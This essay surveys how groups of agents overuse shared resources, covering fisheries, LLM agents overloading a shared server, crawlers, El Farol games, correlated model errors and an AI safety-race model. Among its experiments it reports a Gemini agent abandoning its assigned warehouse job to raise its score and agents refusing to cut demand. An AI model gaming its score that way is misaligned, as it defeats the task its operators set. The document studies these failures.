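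Overfishing can destroy a fish stock's capacity to recover. Suppose that a stock of S tonnes grows each year by 0.4S(1 − S/100) tonnes, and that once it falls below 20 tonnes it cannot recover, even if all fishing stops. At 50 tonnes it grows by 10 a year, its maximum, so crews can take 10 a year indefinitely. If they take 12, the stock falls to 48 after one year and about 40 after five, then drops below 20 in the eleventh. The catch stays at 12 tonnes throughout, so the crews cannot see the decline in their income.

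A threshold also makes it hard to find the cause of harm by examining agents one at a time. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, models agents that each push some measure of success upwards. Raising the measure serves the agents' goals until it reaches a threshold, beyond which raising it harms those goals. No agent can push the measure past the threshold alone, but together they do. A developer who tested any one of these agents in isolation would therefore see only good results.

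Regrowth changes the agents' incentives as well. A crew that leaves a fish in the water is investing, because the fish will breed, but another crew may catch the offspring. A sole owner who cares about future catches has a reason to wait, whereas each of many crews expects only a fraction of what it leaves behind. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) builds this kind of choice into an experiment in which four language-model agents share an energy reserve that regrows under moderate use and degrades under heavy use.

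Computing resources can be of either kind. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider a team of agents that share a pool of credits for an API, the interface through which programs send requests to an online service. The pool refills every day, so if one agent uses up the credits by noon, the others lose only an afternoon's work. They class this with the depletion of fisheries and pastures, because in each case agents that reasonably pursue their own principals' aims degrade what they share. The remedy can be slower for the credits, because a mistake loses at most a day's work.

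Whether a queue recovers from overload depends on how its users behave. When an overloaded service rejects a request, the agent that sent it usually tries again, which adds to the load that caused the rejection. *HiveMind* (2026), which proposes a scheduler for language-model agents that share one API key, identifies this as a known hazard of letting each agent manage its own retries. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect from hoarding, in which users of shared cloud hardware hold on to scarce GPU memory and lengthen the queue for everyone else. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) models how overload can also arise without hoarding, when agents all make their requests at the same moment.

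### Five agents and one server

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents overload a shared resource when they could avoid it. The experiment is one of 15 in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, each testing a different way a group of agents can fail. Five cover the exploitation of incentives, such as sellers drifting towards high prices. Two cover group judgement, such as deference to a supposed expert. Five cover rigid organisation, such as agents that keep following an instruction after it is out of date. The other three cover resource overload, hidden communication and the distortion of messages as agents pass them on.

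In every experiment, the researchers give each agent a role and an objective, fix who can message whom, and decide beforehand what counts as a failure. They then run a simulation with fixed rules, usually three to ten times per condition. Where no simple rule can identify the failure, as with duplicated work, GPT-5 scores the transcripts. With so few runs, the experiments can establish that a failure happens, but only roughly how often.

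The result can also depend on the model. In a warehouse simulation, an agent could raise its score by abandoning its assigned job. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o mini in none. Both models are well behind the current ones, so these frequencies are a poor guide to how today's agents would behave.

In the overload experiment, five agents offer image, text, video, code and voice services from one server. The server can supply 20 teraflops (a measure of computing speed) in each of five rounds. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 teraflops, and its task quality rises with the amount it receives. If the requests total 20 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they total more, the server multiplies each request by (20/total)².

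Huang and colleagues point out that if all five agents ask for 8 teraflops, the requests total 40 and each agent receives 8 × (20/40)² = 2. There was enough for each to have 4. The formula also shows why an agent that cares only about its own quality would never settle for 4. If four agents ask for 4 and the fifth asks for 8, the total is 24. The fifth then receives 5.6, a gain of 1.6, while the others receive 2.8 each, a combined loss of 4.9.

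The same holds whatever the others request. Once the server is oversubscribed, a larger request still gets an agent more computing power as long as the others' combined requests exceed its own, which these limits guarantee. Asking for 8 is therefore strictly dominant for a purely selfish agent. In the resulting equilibrium, the server delivers 10 of its 20 teraflops.

The agents in the experiment were not purely selfish, though, because their prompts gave them the goals of doing their own task well and avoiding triggering the throttle. The prompt ranked task quality first in one condition, ranked avoiding the throttle first in another, and left the order open in the third. After each round, the agents received a report on the allocations and how much the server had cut them.

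None of the three prompts eliminated throttling. The agents lost the most capacity when the prompt put their own task first, and less when it put the common limit first or didn't specify an order. Some agents consistently refused to reduce their requests and counted on others to do so. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither information nor instructions are enough, and that designers need to change the mechanism.

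The selfish condition is weak evidence for this, because agents that rank their own quality first are doing roughly what the designers asked. The condition that put the limit first is stronger evidence, because each agent could have asked for 4, an equal share, and together they would have met both goals. Their failure to do so looks more like poor coordination than greed, though five rounds give a group little time to settle.

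Much of the damage also comes from the throttling formula. If the server multiplied requests by 20/total instead of its square, an agent would still do best by asking for 8. But if all five did so, each would receive 4, and no computing power would be wasted. Excessive requests are harmful in this experiment because overload destroys capacity, as switching overhead does in Jensen and Lesser's processor example. A designer who sees agents asking for too much should therefore first check how this affects the total computing power delivered.

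### Navigation apps

Researchers studying deployed systems are not given a payoff formula. Of these systems, navigation apps come closest to the theory, because they usually offer each driver the fastest available route, which moves traffic towards the equilibrium. The scarce resource is road space, including space on side streets that drivers would not have known about without an app. Drivers who use this space delay other drivers and expose residents of the side streets to noise and danger.

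Whether an app makes drivers slower overall depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose on Pigou's two roads, drivers without the app split evenly out of habit, and drivers with it always take the faster road.

| Drivers with the app | Time with the app | Average time without it | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Half | 45 minutes | 52.5 minutes | 48.75 minutes |
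| All | 60 minutes | – | 60 minutes |

At every stage, a driver does better with the app than without it, yet when everyone uses it, the average driver is 15 minutes worse off than before the app existed. The example assumes that habit happened to produce the best split. If habit had instead sent 80% of drivers down one of two identical roads, an app would even out the traffic and reduce the average travel time. An app with many users could also reach the best split on Pigou's roads by coordinating their routes, but it would have to send half of them down the slower road.

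Estimates for real cities come mostly from simulation. Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2008), in *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled parts of Boston, London and New York and found that, depending on traffic levels, drivers could spend up to about 30% more time travelling under selfish routing than under the best routing. In their simulations, closing certain streets reduced delays, as in Braess's network. The 30% estimate covers selfish route choice in general, including by drivers who rely on experience or a paper map.

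Navigation apps' effects on side streets are easier to see than their effects on a whole region's traffic. In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 of its streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. Traffic counters can measure whether a street has become busier. But to show that apps made the region's traffic worse, a researcher would need to know how the same drivers would have travelled without them, and the app companies hold most of the data that could answer that question.

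### Web crawlers

AI companies use crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, to collect training data and to look up answers for users. Crawlers use a website's bandwidth and processing capacity, which the site's operator pays for. If the site is overloaded, human visitors wait longer or lose access. Operators can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages, but compliance is voluntary.

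The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Bot traffic is more expensive because crawlers work through everything, including obscure pages that the main data centres have to supply. People mostly read popular pages, which large sites keep on servers near their readers, where each visit costs little. The bandwidth that Wikimedia used for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, which the foundation attributed largely to crawlers.

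A single crawler burdens smaller operators more. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. A bug had made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly. This was partly an ordinary software fault, since the crawler's owner gained nothing from the extra copies. But the owner also had little reason to notice, because someone else was paying for most of the traffic.

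Each company that crawls a site makes its own copy of largely the same pages, so the load rises with the number of companies even if none of them is careless. One shared copy could serve them all. Unlike the players in the commons game, the crawlers' owners lose rather little when a site slows down, because they can return at night. The site's operator and readers cannot wait, so most of the harm falls on parties that are not competing for the data.

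Crawling is the best measured of the deployed cases because site operators have server logs and bills. But crawlers that imitate ordinary browsers are hard to count, sites that publish their figures have probably suffered more than most, and numbers from 2024 and 2025 are already old for this kind of traffic.

### Maintainers and reviewers

Language models have made it easy to write a plausible bug report or research paper, but checking one still takes an expert's time, which all submitters draw on. A submitter who might win a reward or recognition has a reason to send in even a weak report, and most of the effort falls on the people who read it. Weak reports also delay good ones, which wait in the same queue.

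Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data-transfer tool curl, described the problem in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The project was receiving about two security reports a week. Three or four members of a seven-person team examined each one, and each person spent between half an hour and three hours on it, so the reports took between 3 and 24 hours of the team's time every week. By July 2025, Stenberg judged about 20% of that year's reports to be worthless machine-written text, and only about 5% had identified a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

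These numbers show that the team was wasting a lot of effort, but not that language models caused most of the waste. If 20% of reports were machine-written junk and 5% were valid, the remaining 75% were neither. Some of those may have involved undetected use of a model, and some described ordinary bugs that were worth fixing. The classification also depends on the judgement of the maintainers, who can recognise a false report more easily than they can tell who or what wrote it.

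Academic reviewing is closer to a true commons, because the people who submit papers often review them too. An author who submits another paper gets the full benefit if it is accepted but does only a small part of the extra reviewing. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 9,500 submissions in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025. Submissions had already roughly tripled between 2017 and 2020, before language models could write a passable paper, so the later increase may not be due to them alone. The number of submissions is a good enough measure of the load on reviewers, but working out how much of it comes from machine writing would require knowing which papers their authors would not otherwise have written.

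## Agents that choose alike

The five agents that shared a server overloaded it because their combined demand exceeded its capacity. Agents can also overload a resource when their average demand is well below capacity, if their choices are correlated so that they tend to use it at the same time.

Suppose each of N agents requests one unit of a resource with probability q, so that they request Nq units on average. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is r, the variance of their total demand is

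Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)r].

A single choice has a variance of q(1 − q), so the total of N independent choices has a variance of Nq(1 − q). A correlation of r between choices adds rq(1 − q) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, so in a large group even a weak correlation can account for most of the variance.

If 100 agents each make a request 45% of the time, independently of one another, demand averages 45 with a standard deviation of about 5. A resource that can serve 60 requests then overloads about 0.1% of the time, by the normal approximation. If the correlation r between any two agents' choices is 0.1, average demand is still 45, but the standard deviation rises to about 16 and the resource overloads about 17% of the time. An observer comparing two agents would hardly notice the difference, because they would make the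 same choice about 55% of the time instead of 50.5%.

Building a bigger system doesn't help. With 10,000 agents and a capacity of 6,000, independent agents would almost never overload the resource, but agents with r = 0.1 would still overload it 17% of the time.

The overload rate also depends on the form the correlation takes and on average demand. Suppose that on one day in ten all 100 agents copy a single random choice, and on other days they choose independently. The correlation r is again 0.1, but overload happens on only about 4.6% of days, nearly always with all 100 agents making a request. If average demand is above capacity, correlation makes overload rarer. With q = 0.65, raising r from 0 to 0.1 cuts the overload rate from about 83% to 61%, although the worst overloads become larger.

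### The El Farol problem

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described this kind of choice using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, and the bar is pleasant only if no more than about 60 turn up. In the version in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), a person gains U from going to an uncrowded bar, loses C_A from going to a crowded one, and gets 0 for staying home. People can't consult each other, so they must decide based only on past attendance.

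When everyone shares a forecast, their choices make it wrong, because they all go to the bar if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd. Arthur therefore gave his simulated customers different sets of forecasting rules, such as last week's attendance or an average of recent weeks. Each customer used whichever of its rules had lately worked best. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60.

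Unlike the commons game, the El Farol problem has efficient equilibria. If exactly 60 people go, none of them would rather be at home, and none of the other 40 would gain by joining. But identical people who cannot communicate have no way to decide which 60 should go. If they all go with the same probability, in equilibrium going must be worth the same as staying at home, so everyone's expected payoff is zero. With U equal to C_A, the bar is overcrowded on nearly half of all nights.

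Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the minority game in 1997. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* recounts that players with diverse strategies stay close to an even split, while players who reason alike swing from one side to the other. Later theorists explained the difference by counting blocs of agents that choose alike. A bloc of s agents that all follow one fair coin toss adds s²/4 to the variance of demand for a side, whereas s independent agents add s/4. Seven agents in a single bloc produce a variance of 12.25, compared with 4.75 for separate blocs of three, three and one, and 1.75 for seven independent agents. If two blocs always do the opposite of each other, their swings cancel.

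### Seven small language models

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested language models in this game. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents ran on six small models, with two agents sharing a model. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families and had 124 million to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose this size because such models could run inside a car or a medical device without an internet connection.

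In each round, a model receives the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. A program adds up the probabilities the model gives to numbers within capacity to get x, the forecast probability that the resource won't overload. Each agent has a disposition p between 0 and 1 and makes a request with probability px + (1 − p)(1 − x). An agent with p = 1 follows its forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. If x is 0.8, for example, the agent with p = 1 makes a request 80% of the time and the agent with p = 0 makes one 20% of the time.

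Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Agents | Result obtained by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, each requesting independently with probability C/N | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical, with dispositions that adapt to rewards | Calculation |
| 3 | Different models that all follow their forecasts | Simulation |
| 4 | Different models with dispositions that adapt | Simulation |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups | Simulation |

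Johnson ran each simulation for 500 rounds from each of 20 random seeds at every capacity, and discarded the first 50 rounds. When the resource could serve fewer than half the agents, level 1 overloaded it least and level 2 most, and levels 4 and 5 also overloaded it often. From capacity 4 upwards, levels 4 and 5 did best, with overload falling close to zero. The curves crossed near a capacity ratio (C/N) of 0.5, and runs with 11 and 15 agents gave a similar crossover. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric vehicles should run identical cheap software if it has two charging stations, but should invest in diverse models that learn if it has five.

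At capacity 1, the agents in level 5 that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, while the resource overloaded in 91.5%. Nearly all of their wins came from holding back, which scores a point in an overloaded round, while making a request loses one. Only 8.5% of rounds avoided overload, and at most one agent could be served in each of those. Even if that agent always belonged to the favoured group, and the group had its usual three members, each member would have used the resource in fewer than 3% of rounds on average.

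The comparison with level 1 is also misleading. Johnson describes this level as a population of identical language models, but its agents request at random, each with probability C/N. Their average demand therefore equals the capacity, which the agents are not supposed to know. The program uses the capacity to calculate the other agents' forecasts, but it doesn't set their average demand to match. A city that installed identical cheap software would get the level 1 result only if the software also knew the ratio of charging stations to vehicles.

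The design may also explain the crossover. The seven starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average one half. If the models' forecasts agree, the average probability of a request is x/2 + (1 − x)/2, which equals one half for any forecast or capacity. The dispositions then change as the agents learn, but Johnson reports that at level 5 demand stays around three or four even when there is room for more. The table gives the overload rates for independent agents that match the capacity and for those that toss fair coins.

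| Capacity | Request with probability C/7 | Toss a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coins involve no language models, yet they do much worse than the baseline when the resource is scarce and much better when it is plentiful, with the crossover between capacities 3 and 4. Their 94% at capacity 1 is close to the 91.5% that Johnson found at level 5. The crossover is therefore weak evidence about the effects of intelligence.

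Grouping seems to have its own effect. With 15 agents, level 5 overloaded the resource 11.9 percentage points less often than level 4 at capacity 6, and 8.9 points more often at capacity 10. Johnson argues that groups limit the size of a herd when the resource is scarce but leave demand too uneven when it is plentiful. The variance formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that groups may widen the swings in demand at every capacity. That would make overload rarer when average demand is above capacity and more common when it is below. The groups come from a program that sorts agents by disposition, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form them unaided. The study is a single-author preprint, and I would not choose charging software based on it.

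### Larger models

In the earlier *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Johnson and Dhwanil Mori told commercial models the number of agents and the capacity. With four agents and a capacity of 2, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Independent coin tosses would overload it in 31.25%. However, the 43 runs also varied the agents' personality prompts and the method of adding randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. Among groups of three large models with a capacity of 1, overload ranged from 25% for agents prompted to be cautious to 89% for agents prompted to be optimistic.

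Mori and Johnson attribute the overload to similar reasoning, but their measurements give this little support. They calculated an effective number of independent agents from the correlations between the agents' choices. For the groups of three, this number was between 2.88 and 2.98, while a control group tossing independent coins scored 2.80. The optimistic agents overloaded the resource mainly because each of them asked for it nearly all the time. They were alike in their average demand, but not in the timing of their requests, which is what r measures. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents that could talk to one another did better, with attendance staying slightly above capacity.

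Agents that crowd one resource may leave another idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. At the final decision in the main test, nine agents still had jobs to do. Server A, which had recovered from a failure, could take six jobs, and server B could take two. The status report still listed A as down, but every agent also received a correct record that A had just completed a job.

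Groups running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to server A and completed about six jobs. This is not an equilibrium, because when all nine agents choose A, each has a six-in-nine chance of a place there but would be certain of one by switching to B. Groups running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Nine agents that each chose A independently with a probability of 0.74 would complete 7.40 jobs on average.

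The researchers then changed how alike the agents were while keeping their average choices almost the same. They gave every agent a number without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others they received nine different ones, with the same set of numbers used overall. Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when the numbers matched and 158 when they differed, but completions rose from 5.12 with matching numbers to 7.25 with different ones. With matching numbers, whole groups tended to make the same choice. Gemini's completions also rose, from 5.50 to 7.25. Haiku chose A every time in both conditions.

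This is the best experimental evidence that correlation itself wastes capacity, because average demand hardly changed. But crowding doesn't always waste capacity. When only six jobs remained, or when there was one more round to go, Haiku's agents all still chose A and lost nothing.

In a simpler test with both servers working, Luna agents swung together between the servers, as in the El Farol problem. All 16 agents first chose server A. The ten that A turned away then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups that could see the previous round's traffic. When the researchers hid the traffic figures, rejected agents mostly retried A, and the jobs finished sooner.

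Even the format of the information agents receive can affect whether they synchronise. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents moved around a circle after reading one another's relative positions. Every group of GPT agents synchronised when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse when the influence between agents was stronger. A test of one model with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether a population will synchronise.

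### Algorithmic monoculture

Agents may also become alike because each has a good reason to use the same tool. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. They showed that welfare can fall when all the firms adopt the same tool, even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces and each firm has good reason to adopt it.

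Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is strong. The firms choose in random order. A firm's own judgement ranks the strong candidate first with probability 50%, second with 30% and last with 20%, independently of the other firm's judgement. A shared tool ranks the strong candidate first with probability 60%, second with 20% and last with 20%. The table lists each firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate, with firm 1's chance first.

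| | Firm 2 uses its own judgement | Firm 2 uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its own judgement** | 41.25%, 41.25% | 38%, 47.5% |
| **Firm 1 uses the tool** | 47.5%, 38% | 40%, 40% |

Each firm does better by using the tool, whatever the other firm does, but both do worse when both use it than when neither does. This is because of cases where the first firm picks a weak candidate. A second firm using its own judgement then chooses the strong candidate 65% of the time, but one using the same tool does so only 50% of the time, because the error behind the first firm's choice also affects the second firm's ranking.

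If welfare counts only the two firms, it is highest when only one of them uses the tool, which gives an 85.5% chance that somebody hires the strong candidate. In equilibrium the chance is 80%, so the price of anarchy is about 1.07. This loss is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives some reason to expect small losses elsewhere. It proves a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves other models of monoculture open. Even when the total loss is modest, the harm can be serious for a candidate whom every firm's system rejects.

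### How alike language models are

Firms can have this problem even when they use different models, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

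Shared errors limit what a user gains by consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

How much of this similarity counts as monoculture depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy enough that both models always get them right, and each model has an independent 40% chance on each of the others. The models still score 70%, but they are now both right or both wrong on 76% of questions, only because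 some questions are harder than others.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for difficulty in this way in the two leaderboard datasets. Most of the apparent excess correlation shrank, and some became slightly negative. However, researchers have to infer how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong, so a question looks hard if all the models share a misconception about it. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, and their similarity appeared only as they added other companies' models. The analysis cannot show whether the models are largely independent or so alike that the method misses their similarity.

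Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Across 38 models and ten sets of tests, some excess agreement on errors remained. This excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most, based on how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. The adjustment doesn't fully account for models failing together on hard questions, so Jo and colleagues' objection still partly applies.

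When every model gets a question wrong, a majority vote among them is also wrong, whatever the cause. The cause matters when deciding what to do next, because replacing one model with another may correct a shared misconception but won't make a hard question easier.

Crowding depends on agents making the same choices, which they can do even when there is no correct answer. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) points out that being wrong in the same way doesn't imply wanting the same things, or the reverse. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents want the same things by asking 16 models and 301 people open questions such as "name any city in the world". Some subjects simply had to answer, some would receive a reward for matching another subject, and others would receive one for differing. The table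 shows the share of pairs that gave the same answer.

| Pair | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but copies of a model tended to pick the same one. Raising the randomness of the output made their answers differ more, but still not as much as people's. The best reasoning models came closer, matching a copy of themselves only 11% or 12% of the time when rewarded for differing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the averages may be too pessimistic for current ones. However, four of the five models in the two-server experiment were newer, and they still tended to make the same choice.

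Using different companies' models helps less if they respond alike to the same events. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) gave two other companies' models the histories on which Gemini 2.0 Flash had based 240 decisions in a game about forming conventions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini 95.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini 94.2%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Agents also become more alike when they can see one another's choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that showing agents the current recommendations moved them several times further from their independent judgements than download counts had moved people in a well-known music experiment, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

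### The 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

In their account, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then started selling, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra trading raised the volume,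 so the fund's program sold faster.

Many firms' automated systems then paused because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Some firms chose to offer worse prices and others chose to withdraw, leaving so few buyers that some shares briefly traded for a cent. An automatic five-second halt in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and futures prices began to recover.

The withdrawal was a case of correlated choices, since many systems reacted to the same falling prices at about the same time. A pause protects the firm that makes it, but when most buyers pause together, sellers have few buyers left. The regulators did not find that the firms ran the same algorithm, and they did not measure how similar the algorithms were. They attributed the initial fall to a large order in a market with too few buyers, and reported that firms withdrew for various reasons, including doubts about their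 data and limits on how much they could lose. The crash is therefore good evidence that separately designed programs can fail together when they react to a common signal, but it does not show that these programs were designed alike.

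## Prizes for being ahead of the others

High-frequency trading firms spend heavily to be faster than one another. A firm that reacts to news in ten microseconds earns nothing from its speed if a rival reacts in nine. Interactions like this are contests, in which agents spend resources to win a prize that does not grow with their spending. Only relative position counts, so if every contestant doubles its effort, each has the same chance of winning but has spent more.

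### The Tullock contest

The standard model takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. Each of n contestants spends an amount xᵢ, and its chance of winning the prize V is its share of the total spending X, as in a lottery where contestants buy tickets. Contestant i expects to earn

V·xᵢ/X − xᵢ.

One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X², so the unit brings in V(X − xᵢ)/X² and costs 1. In equilibrium these are equal. If the contestants are identical and each spends x, then X = nx, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each therefore spends

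x = V(n − 1)/n²,

and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100, this gives:

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spent | Each earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

As the number of contestants, n, grows, each spends less but their total spending rises. If they drew lots for the prize instead, they would keep all 100 between them, so the price of anarchy, counting only the contestants' payoffs, is n.

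When two contestants compete for a prize worth 100, one that raises its spending from 25 to 26 improves its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. The extra chance is worth 0.98 to it, but its rival loses the same amount, so together they are worse off by the one unit spent.

Making effort cheaper doesn't reduce this waste. Suppose contestants compete by sending letters, and a new tool halves the cost of a letter for everyone. Under the formula, each contestant still spends the same amount of money, so each sends twice as many letters, and anyone who has to read them is worse off.

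### Useful effort and certain winners

These calculations assume that the effort is worthless to everyone else. If each unit of spending also gives the public a benefit b, the net loss is (1 − b) times total spending. Two contestants who spend a combined 50 on a prize of 100 waste 20 if b is 0.6. If b is 1.5, their effort produces a net gain of 25, and a larger prize would be better still. Competition to do research or improve products can work like this.

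The public benefit per unit of effort often falls as contestants join, because they duplicate one another's work. If five laboratories race to find the same molecule, the public still gets only one molecule. Contests are most wasteful when a small lead is worth a lot to the winner and almost nothing to anyone else. For example, a laboratory that finishes a week early may collect the whole prize, while the public gains only a week's earlier use.

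In Tullock's lottery, spending more only improves the odds, but in an all-pay auction the contestant that spends the most wins for certain, and the others still pay. Two equal contestants can't settle on fixed amounts, because each would want to spend slightly more than the other until the prize no longer covered the cost. In equilibrium, each picks an amount uniformly at random between 0 and the prize's value, V. A contestant that spends x then wins with probability x/V and earns V·x/V − x on average, which is zero for every x. Each contestant spends V/2 on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize, compared with half of it in the lottery.

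Contestants waste less when one of them starts ahead, and they waste the most when they are closely matched. Suppose the prize is worth V and one contestant has a head start worth h, which its rival must match before having any chance. The leader could guarantee a win by spending V − h, so it expects to earn at least h. In equilibrium, it earns exactly h on average and its rival averages zero. Since someone always gets the prize, total spending must average V − h. With a prize of 100 and a head start of 40, that is 60.

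### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a contest in which competitors give up safety rather than money. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

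A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The number e, called enmity in the model, is how much more a team gets from its own success than from a rival's. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level s and win with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

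- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ.
- Its system becomes riskier in the races that it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n.

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, s is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If all the teams had chosen full safety, each would have had the same chance of winning and there would have been no disasters. Counting only the teams, the price of anarchy is 1/s, which is 2 with two teams and 5 with five.

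If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up could win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which would earn it about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader prevents this by choosing s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is large enough. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% risk of disaster. As in the all-pay auction, competition is most harmful when the race is close.

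In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams cut safety the most. The formulas for the three cases give these disaster probabilities when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
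| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. This is because a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The model assumes a single winner, a single choice of safety level, and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. It also assumes that teams understand the risk they are taking and that only that risk discourages them from building an unsafe system. The incentive to neglect safety would be weaker if customers refused to buy unsafe products, courts made developers pay for accidents, or safety research also made systems more capable. The percentages come from chosen units rather than data, so the model is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for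 their size.

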